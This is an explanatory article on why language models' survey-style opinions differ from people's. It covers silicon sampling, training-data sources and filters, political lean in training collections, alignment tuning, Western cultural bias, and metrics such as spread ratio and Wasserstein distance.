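# Why language models answer differently from people: training text, alignment tuning and the loss of variety in opinion

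## How language models are made and how their answers are compared with people's

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for opinions and advice as well as facts. Researchers and companies also put survey questions to the models and treat the replies as data about a human population. Compared with real survey answers, the replies tend to be closer to Western views, vary less and lean towards agreement. How developers train a model and how researchers question it both contribute to these differences.

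### Simulated survey respondents

Using language models as survey respondents is usually called silicon sampling, and the practice goes back to *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023). They used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. They took real respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each person's recorded traits into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3 then continued the text, and they read the simulated vote from the continuation. The simulated Republican share for 2012 was 39.1 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent in the survey. For 2016 it was 43.2 per cent compared with 47.7, and for 2020 it was 47.2 per cent compared with 41.2. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was between 0.90 and 0.94.

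That correlation is high, but the task was partly easy because the backstories in *Out of One, Many* included party and ideology. A strong Republican's vote, for example, is easy to predict. The match was weak among independents, for whom party gives little guidance.

The method still spread quickly. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a 2025 review in which silicon sampling made up 34 per cent of the papers on language models and surveys. According to *Tastes without distinction* (2026), which applies the method to cultural tastes, prompting a model with a respondent's traits has become the dominant way to simulate attitudes in political science. Market researchers also sell the method, and their trade body Esomar has issued guidance for buyers. In a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, one commercial method reproduced people's rankings of the products by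 purchase intent about 90 per cent as reliably as people repeat their own.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), who report that last result in *Answering the persona, not the person*, also ran a stricter test. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the answers to 15 attitude questions person by person. The answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, both 2025 models, correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical human answer for the given profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the particular person behind it. Real people's answers correlate with the typical answer at only 0.44, because people with the same profile differ. A simulated sample can therefore get rankings and group averages about right while being a poor guide to individuals. This partly explains why optimists and sceptics about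 the method can both cite good data.

### From web text to assistant

Developers make an assistant in stages, using different material at each. Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. If 60 per cent of passages with the same opening continue with "agree" and 40 per cent with "disagree", the sum is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to reproduce the disagreement among its sources in the same proportions.

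This stage produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, explains that a base model continues a text rather than answering it. Given a survey question, it may well produce another one.

Few developers publish the data they use at each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models from the web crawl to the rewards used at the end of training. The pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76.1 per cent of it, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent, program code 6.9 per cent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 per cent. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents, filtered out spam, adult content and text that a language classifier did not recognise as English, and then removed duplicates, which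 left a pool of 9.7 billion.

A shorter stage called midtraining followed, using another 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The team included example instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on assistant-style text. Much of the research on opinions compares a base model with its tuned version, but the base model may not simply reflect the web.

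Alignment tuning turns the base model into an assistant. It starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the team used 2.15 million examples. About 300,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and roughly two thirds of the examples concerned mathematics, code, reasoning puzzles, tool use and precise instructions. Other models wrote most of the answers. For instance, the team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies in the older data with replies by GPT-4.1. The team also filtered out examples with excessive Chinese text or Chinese political values in the reasoning. Developers rarely state openly that they screen training data for political content.

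The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

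The preferences originally came from people. In the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models* (2026), human labellers supplied example answers and compared the model's outputs. The labellers were a narrow and unrepresentative group, and the data were almost entirely in English. For Olmo 3, models did most of this work. In one set of answer pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. In another set, a GPT model judges several answers and the worst becomes the rejected one. Such pairs can teach a model preferences that nobody intended. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that the preferred answers were usually much longer, so they limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the conversational data to keep the model from learning to be verbose.

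The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the program compares the result with the known answer or runs tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Opinions also enter this stage, although they have no known answer to check. About 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts for the chat version of Olmo 3 were general conversation, some of it from a collection that includes political debates. Another language model scored each answer to these conversation prompts between 0 and 1.

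Training the base model for the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days of computing. Alignment tuning took only about nine, but it changed what the model was trained to do. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often writers say each thing. From instruction tuning onwards, the model is trained to give answers that are good by the standard of a labeller, a stronger model or a verifier.

### Speaking as itself and speaking for others

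There are two ways to ask a language model for an opinion. A user may ask whether immigration is good for a country, and the reply counts as the model's own answer because nobody told it whose view to give. A researcher may instead use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) builds such descriptions from records in the World Values Survey, a survey of attitudes across many countries. One description, about 60 words long, presents a 68-year-old Australian man who is traditional, respectful of authority, generally trusting and Roman Catholic. The model then returns a single number on the question's scale.

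A model's answer to a persona prompt is a prediction, and survey data can show it to be wrong. It is less clear what a model's own answer ought to match, since no single respondent holds the average view of a population either. The usual worry is that an assistant with millions of users expresses opinions closer to those of some groups than others. Santurkar and colleagues found this, according to the review of sceptical literature in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). That finding does not show whether the same model could describe the other groups well if asked to. Likewise, the favourable results in *Out of One, Many* concern GPT-3 with a backstory and do not show how it would answer without one.

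Comparing a model with a population requires a whole distribution of answers. Researchers can get one by asking the model to answer as thousands of personas and counting the replies, by reading off the probability it gives to each answer option, or by asking it to state percentages for a group. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 20 datasets, uses probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, because stated percentages gave clearly better results for tuned models. This is a sensible way to measure each model's best performance, but it means that a gap between a base model and a tuned model in the results reflects the method of questioning as well as the training. The format of the question can also shift answers.

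### Three kinds of mismatch

Answers can miss a population in three ways, and studies that report a single score tend to run them together.

Location error is the distance between the model's average answer and the population's. For example, GPT-3 overstated the Republican vote in 2020 by six points. Lost spread means the answers vary too little, whatever their average. The third kind of mismatch is a shift towards agreeing with the person who asks or towards the answer that makes the respondent look good.

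An example from Ziaei shows all three. The World Values Survey asks whether a man is justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o answered 1 for every simulated respondent in all eleven countries with data. Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95, and Nigerian respondents averaged 2.23. For Kenya, the location error is therefore 2.44 points, the simulated answers have no spread, and the answer is the one most people would approve of.

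Researchers cannot identify the cause from the numbers alone. A model could answer 1 every time because condemnation dominates its training text, because tuning leaves only the most common answer, or because training rewarded replies that sound morally right. To identify a shift towards agreement, researchers need a second condition, such as putting the same question to the model on behalf of users with opposite views, or asking about a statement and then about its reverse. If the answer changes to match the user's view or the wording, it was not a stable estimate of anyone's opinion.

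Survey answers are an imperfect measure of attitudes because people misreport, change their minds and want to look good. Suchecki and Florès therefore treat each human answer as one noisy observation of an attitude.

### Measuring the distance

Four measures recur in this research. Let pₖ be the share of people who choose option k on a scale with K options, and let qₖ be the corresponding share of the model's answers.

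The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the two spreads are equal, and 0 means the model's answers are all the same. At 0.5, the model's answers have half the standard deviation of people's answers and a quarter of the variance. The ratio is sometimes above 1, which means the model's answers vary more than people's.

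The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how many answers move and how far. On a scale of K options spaced one point apart, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative shares at options 1 to K − 1.

Total variation distance, ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, regardless of how far each answer moves. If everyone in a population answers 1, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 5 both have a total variation distance of 1, but their Wasserstein-1 distances are 1 and 4.

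Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all options are equally popular. Dividing it by log K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues use this normalised form to sort questions by how much people disagree about them.

Suppose people are polarised on a question with a five-point scale, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Model A always answers near the middle. Model B's answers follow most of the human pattern, but with a fifth of the respondents moved from one end of the scale to the other.

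| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Spread ratio | Wasserstein-1 | Total variation | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | – | – | – | 0.93 |
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 3.8 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

The variance of the human answers is 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6, so their standard deviation is 1.61. Model A's variance is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.45, so the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one is 0.28. The cumulative shares are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 for people and 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for the model. They differ by 0.3 at each of the four steps, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The individual shares differ by 0.3 at each end and 0.6 in the middle, which adds up to 1.2, and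 half of that is 0.6.

Model A has no location error, so a comparison of averages alone would show a perfect match, even though the model gives moderate answers where the public is divided. Model B's average is off by 0.8 points, but its answers are closer to the public's on both distance measures.

Hu and colleagues convert total variation into a score: 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform)), where uniform means an equal share for every option. A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. On the table's question, the uniform guess is 0.2 from the human answers, so Model B would score 0 and Model A −200. For the published scores, they average the denominator over each dataset so that questions with nearly even answers don't produce extreme values. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below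 zero.

Many evaluations instead report accuracy, which is the share of respondents whose exact answer the model reproduces. Answers with less variety can score higher on this measure. On the six questions that Ziaei held back for testing, GPT-4o scored 52.8 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for a rule that always gives each question's most common answer. A rule that gives the most common answer within each country scored 63.2 per cent, higher than any of the models, with a spread ratio of exactly 0.

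It also matters which people researchers include when they calculate the spread. The variance of human answers splits into a part between profiles and a part within them: Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)], where Y is the answer and X the profile. In the European data of Suchecki and Florès, the profile accounts for only 19.2% of the human variance. A simulator that always gave the correct mean answer for each profile would therefore have a spread ratio of √0.192, or about 0.44.

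The answers of the two models tested depended on the profile far more than people's do. The profile explained variance equal to 0.617 of the human total for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. It also explained 0.695 and 0.731 of each model's own variance, and together these figures imply overall spread ratios of roughly 0.94 and 0.80. Gemini's overall spread is therefore close to the human one, but the variance that remains after accounting for the profile is only about a third of the human amount for Gemini and about a fifth for GPT-5-mini. The models exaggerated differences between kinds of people, which made up for missing differences among people of the same kind. Because a spread ratio for a whole sample can hide this flattening, the ratio within a country or group is more informative.

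All of these measures compare answers one question at a time, so they don't show whether models reproduce the combinations of answers that real people give. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's complete set of answers as a point and measured how far real respondents lay from the nearest simulated respondent. On two US surveys, all six models left real respondents without a close simulated counterpart. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a baseline that drew each answer from the human totals for that question, ignoring any connection between answers.

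## Whose writing is in the training text

The views in a base model depend on whose writing it learned from, and those writers are not chosen to represent the population. A person's writing reaches a model only if the person is online and publishes on an open web page, a crawler fetches that page, and the developer's filters let it through. Each of these steps excludes some groups more than others.

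### From people to web pages

The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet, and most of them live in low- and middle-income countries. Many internet users write mainly in private messages or behind a login, where public crawlers do not go. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) note in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that even a very large Persian corpus may consist mostly of news and blogs, with little private conversation or regional speech.

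The people and organisations that publish openly are a mixed group. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and ranked the sites by how well other sites link to them. In August 2026, the lowest-ranked 99 per cent of domains held 70.5 per cent of the pages with a usable amount of text. Their owners are typically small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Universities, news outlets, public bodies and established companies dominate another 26.7 per cent of these pages. Much of this text was written to advertise or inform, rather than to answer survey questions.

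The crawler also misses part of the open web. It skips pages that site owners ask it not to crawl, and it limits the load it puts on each server. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented as a result.

### Languages and regions

English was the main language of 40.58 per cent of pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to figures that Mortazavi and colleagues collected. Turkish had 1.35 per cent, Persian 0.70 and Arabic 0.65. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, set slightly older crawl figures beside each language's share of the world's speakers:

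| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has about 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. The number of speakers explains only part of how many pages a language has, since Persian has slightly more pages than Arabic but far fewer speakers. Smaller languages can be almost absent. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in such languages, reports that Assamese has 23.6 million speakers but accounts for 0.004 per cent of pages, about a seventieth of its speakers' share of the world's population.

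These shares are approximate because they count each page by its main language, regardless of length, and the detector Common Crawl uses recognises only 160 languages. *M-GATE* adds that the counts probably understate languages with non-Latin scripts. Volunteers have contributed more than 4,700 non-English web addresses since October 2024. Each address can lead the crawler to many pages, but the effort is still small compared with an archive that held 2.16 billion pages in October 2026.

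Language is a poor guide to where a writer lives, because people in India, Nigeria and the Netherlands also publish in English. Web addresses give another rough indication. In Common Crawl's 2026 figures, 29.70 per cent of pages had European addresses, 8.89 per cent Asian, 2.97 per cent South American and 0.61 per cent African. Another 44.95 per cent had addresses ending in .com or .net, which anyone can register, so the true African share could be several times higher and still be very small.

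When a language has few web pages, a handful of publishers can represent all its speakers in the training text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state media in FineWeb-2, a multilingual pretraining dataset. State outlets supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen pages and 5.3 per cent of the Arabic pages, but only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages, because Chinese has so much other text. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a similar scarcity in Common Crawl's news archive, where some small languages have a single publisher in some months and none in others. A model that learns such a language from the web may therefore also learn a government's positions.

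### What the filters keep

Developers discard most of what the crawler collects. For Olmo 3, they kept only 3.8 per cent of the web documents. Some of the discarded documents were duplicates, so removing them did not necessarily remove their writers. The English filter had a clearer effect, because it removed nearly everyone who publishes in another language. Academics are a small profession, but in the finished mix, Dolma 3, their PDFs contribute more than 300 times as much text as Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined.

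Many developers also use a quality filter. They choose a reference set of good text, train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that score highest. "Quality" here means resemblance to the reference set. If a kind of writing makes up a share r of the reference set and a share w of the web, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from both gives it the score r / (r + w). Writing that makes up 1 per cent of the web scores 0.67 if it makes up 2 per cent of the reference set, but 0.09 if it makes up 0.1 per cent. A cut-off at 0.5 removes it completely in the second case. The filter can therefore remove all of a group's writing just because that writing is rare in the reference set.

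Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which used books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to as its reference set. They ran the filter on articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, although the scores did not correspond to factual reliability or literary acclaim. In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million pages on which website owners describe themselves. Some quality filters in effect selected by topic, and language filters missed English text from some parts of the world.

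Newer filters use other examples of good text. For DCLM, a 2024 collection, the examples were answers from an instruction-tuning set, largely written by GPT-4, and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. The filter kept the top-scoring tenth of pages. For FineWeb-Edu, from the same year, a language model scored a sample of pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier was trained to predict those scores. Both filters probably favour people who explain things in an orderly way over people who chat, complain or tell stories. They also let a language model's output influence which text is used for pretraining, well before alignment tuning.

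Developers filter some languages more strictly than others. The training data for *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented multilingual model, included only the top 10 or 33 per cent of documents in 20 large languages and a random sample of documents in the others. Hindi, one of the randomly sampled languages, has 0.45 per cent of the documents in FineWeb-2, less than a sixth of the Dutch share. German writers therefore face much stronger selection for style than Hindi writers, whose text is scarce to begin with.

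*DCAD-2000* (2025) filters documents without a reference set. It computes eight statistics for each document, including word repetition, the share of special characters and perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text), and removes documents that deviate from the typical values. This catches spam and broken pages in many languages. It could also remove pages by people who mix languages or spell a dialect as they speak it, since those pages are unusual on the same measures.

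### The political content of training data

A narrow set of writers distorts a model's opinions only if their views differ from those of other people. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured those views in the training data. They chose three models with published and mostly separate data: Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, Falcon2 with 11 billion and Pythia with 12 billion. They excluded code and mathematics, then drew uniform random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other large collections, and took all of the roughly 255,000 documents in Olmo's preference data. After removing non-English text, they used two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one label was neutral, they used the other one. If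 one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's.

| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
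| Instruction examples | Olmo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection, by at least 1.66 to 1 and at most 6.29 to 1. Political text is a small part of each, making up about 5.4 per cent of documents in the pretraining data and 2.5 per cent in the tuning data.

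The political imbalance in the pretraining data is too small to produce uniform answers. In Dolma 3, 36 per cent of the political documents lean right, so a model that reproduced this mix would express right-leaning views more than a third of the time. Its average view would be skewed, but most of the disagreement would remain. The instruction examples are much more one-sided, with only 14 per cent of their political documents leaning right. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or instruction tuning matters more for the finished model.

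Labelling errors make these ratios less precise. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on articles from large US news sites that human annotators had labelled. It correctly identified 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, and most of its errors were labelling left-leaning articles as neutral. If it missed documents at the same rates in Dolma 3, the true ratio there would be about 2.25 rather than 1.77.

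False alarms are harder to correct for. The classifier labelled 14 per cent of the neutral news articles as political. Its error rate on general web text must be lower, because it marked only 6 per cent of Dolma 3 as political. But nearly all web documents are neutral, so even a 2 per cent error rate would produce about a third of the documents marked political. The ratio would then depend partly on whether neutral documents were more often mislabelled as left or as right. In a second test, on documents from Olmo's pretraining data, recall was better, at 81 per cent on the left and 89 per cent on the right. However, that test contained no neutral documents, so it could not measure how often the classifier mislabels them.

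The definitions of left and right are also American. The classifier's instructions list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the legal name.

Ceron and colleagues also checked for the skew without judging each text, by counting documents from news outlets with a known slant. In Dolma 3, 84.6 per cent of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This supports the direction of the skew but is weaker evidence of its size, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79 per cent) were left-leaning.

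### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the training data with the models' own answers. They used 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one supporting free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model answered 72 versions of each statement 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. Averaging the answers gave each model a score from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour) on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents in the training data supported or opposed each policy. The data's score was (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O is the number opposed. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset,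 five of which involved versions of Olmo 3.

With only eight data points, the correlation has a wide margin of error. The usual method converts r = 0.88 to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 1.38, with a standard error of 1 / √(8 − 3) = 0.45. Converting the 95 per cent interval for z back to a correlation gives 0.46 to 0.98, which matches the published interval for Falcon2. Squaring those limits shows that differences between issues in the data could account for anything from about a fifth to nearly all of the differences in the model. For Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, the interval includes zero.

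The eight issues are not independent tests either. Supporting four of the policies counts as left-leaning, and supporting the other four counts as right-leaning. On balance, the documents in RefinedWeb support the first four and oppose the rest. By the published document counts, a model that took the left-leaning side on every issue with equal strength would have scores that correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon2, which was trained on that text. The high correlation therefore shows mainly that the data and the models lean the same way. Law and order has one of the weakest scores in most of the datasets and most of the models, which is some sign of a closer link. Researchers could test this properly by scoring every issue from left to right before correlating, so that a shared lean no longer raises the result.

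A correlation also doesn't measure level or scale. If a model's scores were all twice as strong as those in the data, the two would still correlate perfectly, even though the model overstated every majority. The pretraining collections correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's scores will resemble those of data it never saw almost as much as those of its own training data. Ceron and colleagues state that their result is an association. Establishing a cause would require changing the political mix of the training data, training again and measuring the difference.

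Using language models as the classifiers adds a further difficulty. If GPT-5.4 mini tends to read ambiguous text as agreeing with positions that chatbots usually take, the scores for the data will move towards the scores for the models, and the correlation will rise even if the data has no influence on the models. The human check covers only 200 documents, of which between 26 and 68 took a position on any one issue, and the two annotators agreed only moderately on some issues. Averaged over the issues, 78 per cent of the labels GPT-5.4 mini assigned matched the human labels, and it found 84 per cent of the labels it should have assigned. This is accurate enough to establish a general direction, but to rule out a shared bias, the check would need to show that the errors fall equally on both sides of each issue.

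### Model-written text on the web and in training sets

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 per cent of usable pages in the August 2026 web crawl contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. They corrected for the errors of their two detectors, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, where nearly every detection had to be a false positive. The estimate includes pages that people wrote and a model only revised, so the share that models wrote outright must be lower.

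Model text is displacing the writing of ordinary people faster than that of large institutions, which matters for variety. Nearly four fifths of the growth in model text since the end of 2021 came from the weakly linked sites of small businesses, local groups and individuals. Model text appears on 29.5 per cent of pages at .com addresses, compared with about 6 per cent at US government and university addresses. It is also more common on pages that are only in English (32.8 per cent) than on pages with no English (17.0 per cent).

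Developers also add model-written text on purpose. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, and Wilson and colleagues note that other models generated around 40 per cent of them.

Theory suggests that the effect of training on model output on variety depends on whether developers keep the original human text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each generation fits a normal distribution to a sample. If each generation learns only from the previous one's output, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, because a limited sample misses some rare values and later generations cannot recover them. If developers instead keep the original human data and add each generation's output to it, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) of the original, where n is the number of samples per generation.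 For n = 200, that is 99.2 per cent.

This result changes when only the samples closest to some preferred target enter the growing collection. The average then moves to the target and the variance again falls to zero, though more slowly than when model output replaces human data. A web quality filter also favours text close to a reference, so a strict filter on a web full of model text could have a similar effect. However, the theory assumes that no new human writing arrives after the first generation, whereas roughly three quarters of the pages in the 2026 crawl still showed no sign of a language model.

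The evidence from real text mostly concerns style. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews experiments in which models produced less varied language after training on synthetic text. It also cites falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing, which suggests that people's prose is converging as they use these tools. People can write in the same style and still disagree, so these findings do not establish that the range of opinions in training text has narrowed. Comparing the opinions expressed in successive web crawls, with and without the pages that detectors flag as AI-written, would show whether it has.

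## Why models answer like Western populations and reduce other groups to stereotypes

If the people who write most of the web shape a model's opinions, its default answers should resemble those of people in rich, English-speaking countries more than those of people elsewhere. International surveys largely confirm this. Naming a country or group in the prompt makes the answers more like that group's, but often exaggerates them into a stereotype, because people outside the group write much of the text that mentions it.

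### Which countries the default answers resemble

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 of them from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the rest from the World Values Survey. They named the set GlobalOpinionQA and put it to an assistant built by Anthropic. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options with the shares of people in each country who chose them. The similarity between the model and a country is an average over the n questions that the country's respondents answered:

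S = (1/n) Σ (1 − D(p, q))

Here p is the distribution of people's answers, q is the model's, and m is their midpoint, (p + q)/2. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, √(H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)), where H is entropy. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, but 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose it. If all other replies count as one option, the similarity is 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. The American figure is low because Americans were divided and the model was almost certain. The score therefore combines two kinds of error, favouring a different answer from the population and showing too little variety of opinion. Across all questions, the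 model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used only the World Values Survey, with 94,278 respondents in 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT, then correlated its average answers with each nation's over 262 survey variables. The United States and Uruguay were closest to GPT, while Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. Among the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, more distant nations matched GPT less well (r = −0.70). Richer countries matched it better, with a correlation of 0.85 between the match and income per head. However, GPT was an outlier from all the nations on two of the main dimensions in the data, so even the closest nations did not necessarily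 answer much as it did.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a task that involves no opinions. Asked to pair two of the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) tend to choose "hair" and "beard", which belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often choose "hair" and "shampoo", which are used together. Across 20 such sets, GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Training an assistant to give inoffensive opinions is unlikely to have this effect, which suggests that it comes from the training text.

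A third comparison placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten survey questions to two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and environmental protection. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told five GPT models released between 2020 and 2024 to answer as an average human being. They measured each model's distance on the map from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the traditional–secular axis varied.

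Newer models and models from other developers show the same lean. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test on 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four models from Chinese developers. All ten that they could place fell in the self-expression half of the map. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and the Arabic-targeted AceGPT, refused too many questions to be placed. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found a systematic skew in open-weight models. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the answers of a "typical person" fell in the map's Catholic European zone. The Economist gave the survey to 25 models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash. According to the investor Tunguz, most landed in the self-expression half, though far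 apart from one another.

The general direction is well established, but a single model's exact position is much less certain, because Nguyen and Ahmad could move one model by 2.4 map units just by changing the prompt's tone.

The cause is harder to establish from these results. Tao and colleagues suggest that it could be the skewed training text, the English prompts or the values of an American development team. Chinese models lean the same way, which counts against American values as a general explanation. Developers everywhere train on text from the web, which has far more pages in English than in any other language, and this would explain the shared lean. Durmus and colleagues also found that the amount of preference training had no strong effect on which countries their model resembled. This too suggests a source earlier than preference training, although they tested only one family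 of models. Nguyen and Ahmad, however, argue that a model's place on the map reflects the survey method at least as much as the training data.

### What models can say about a country when asked

A model has learned more than its default answers show. Its training text may contain plenty about Jordanian opinion that the model uses only when someone mentions Jordan. If so, the Western lean would reflect whose opinions the model gives by default, and a short instruction could correct it.

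Tao and colleagues tested this by telling the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance between its answers and the real country's by about a third, from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o could therefore reproduce Jordanian averages that were far from its own answers, and the objection is clearly right in cases like this one.

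But for 29 per cent of countries, the instruction either failed to improve the match or made it worse. Naming Finland increased the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Finland's from 0.20 to 2.43, so the answers must have moved at least 2.2 units from a position that was almost correct. The distances for Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by similar amounts. Taiwan was already 2.40 units away, and naming it increased the distance to 3.94.

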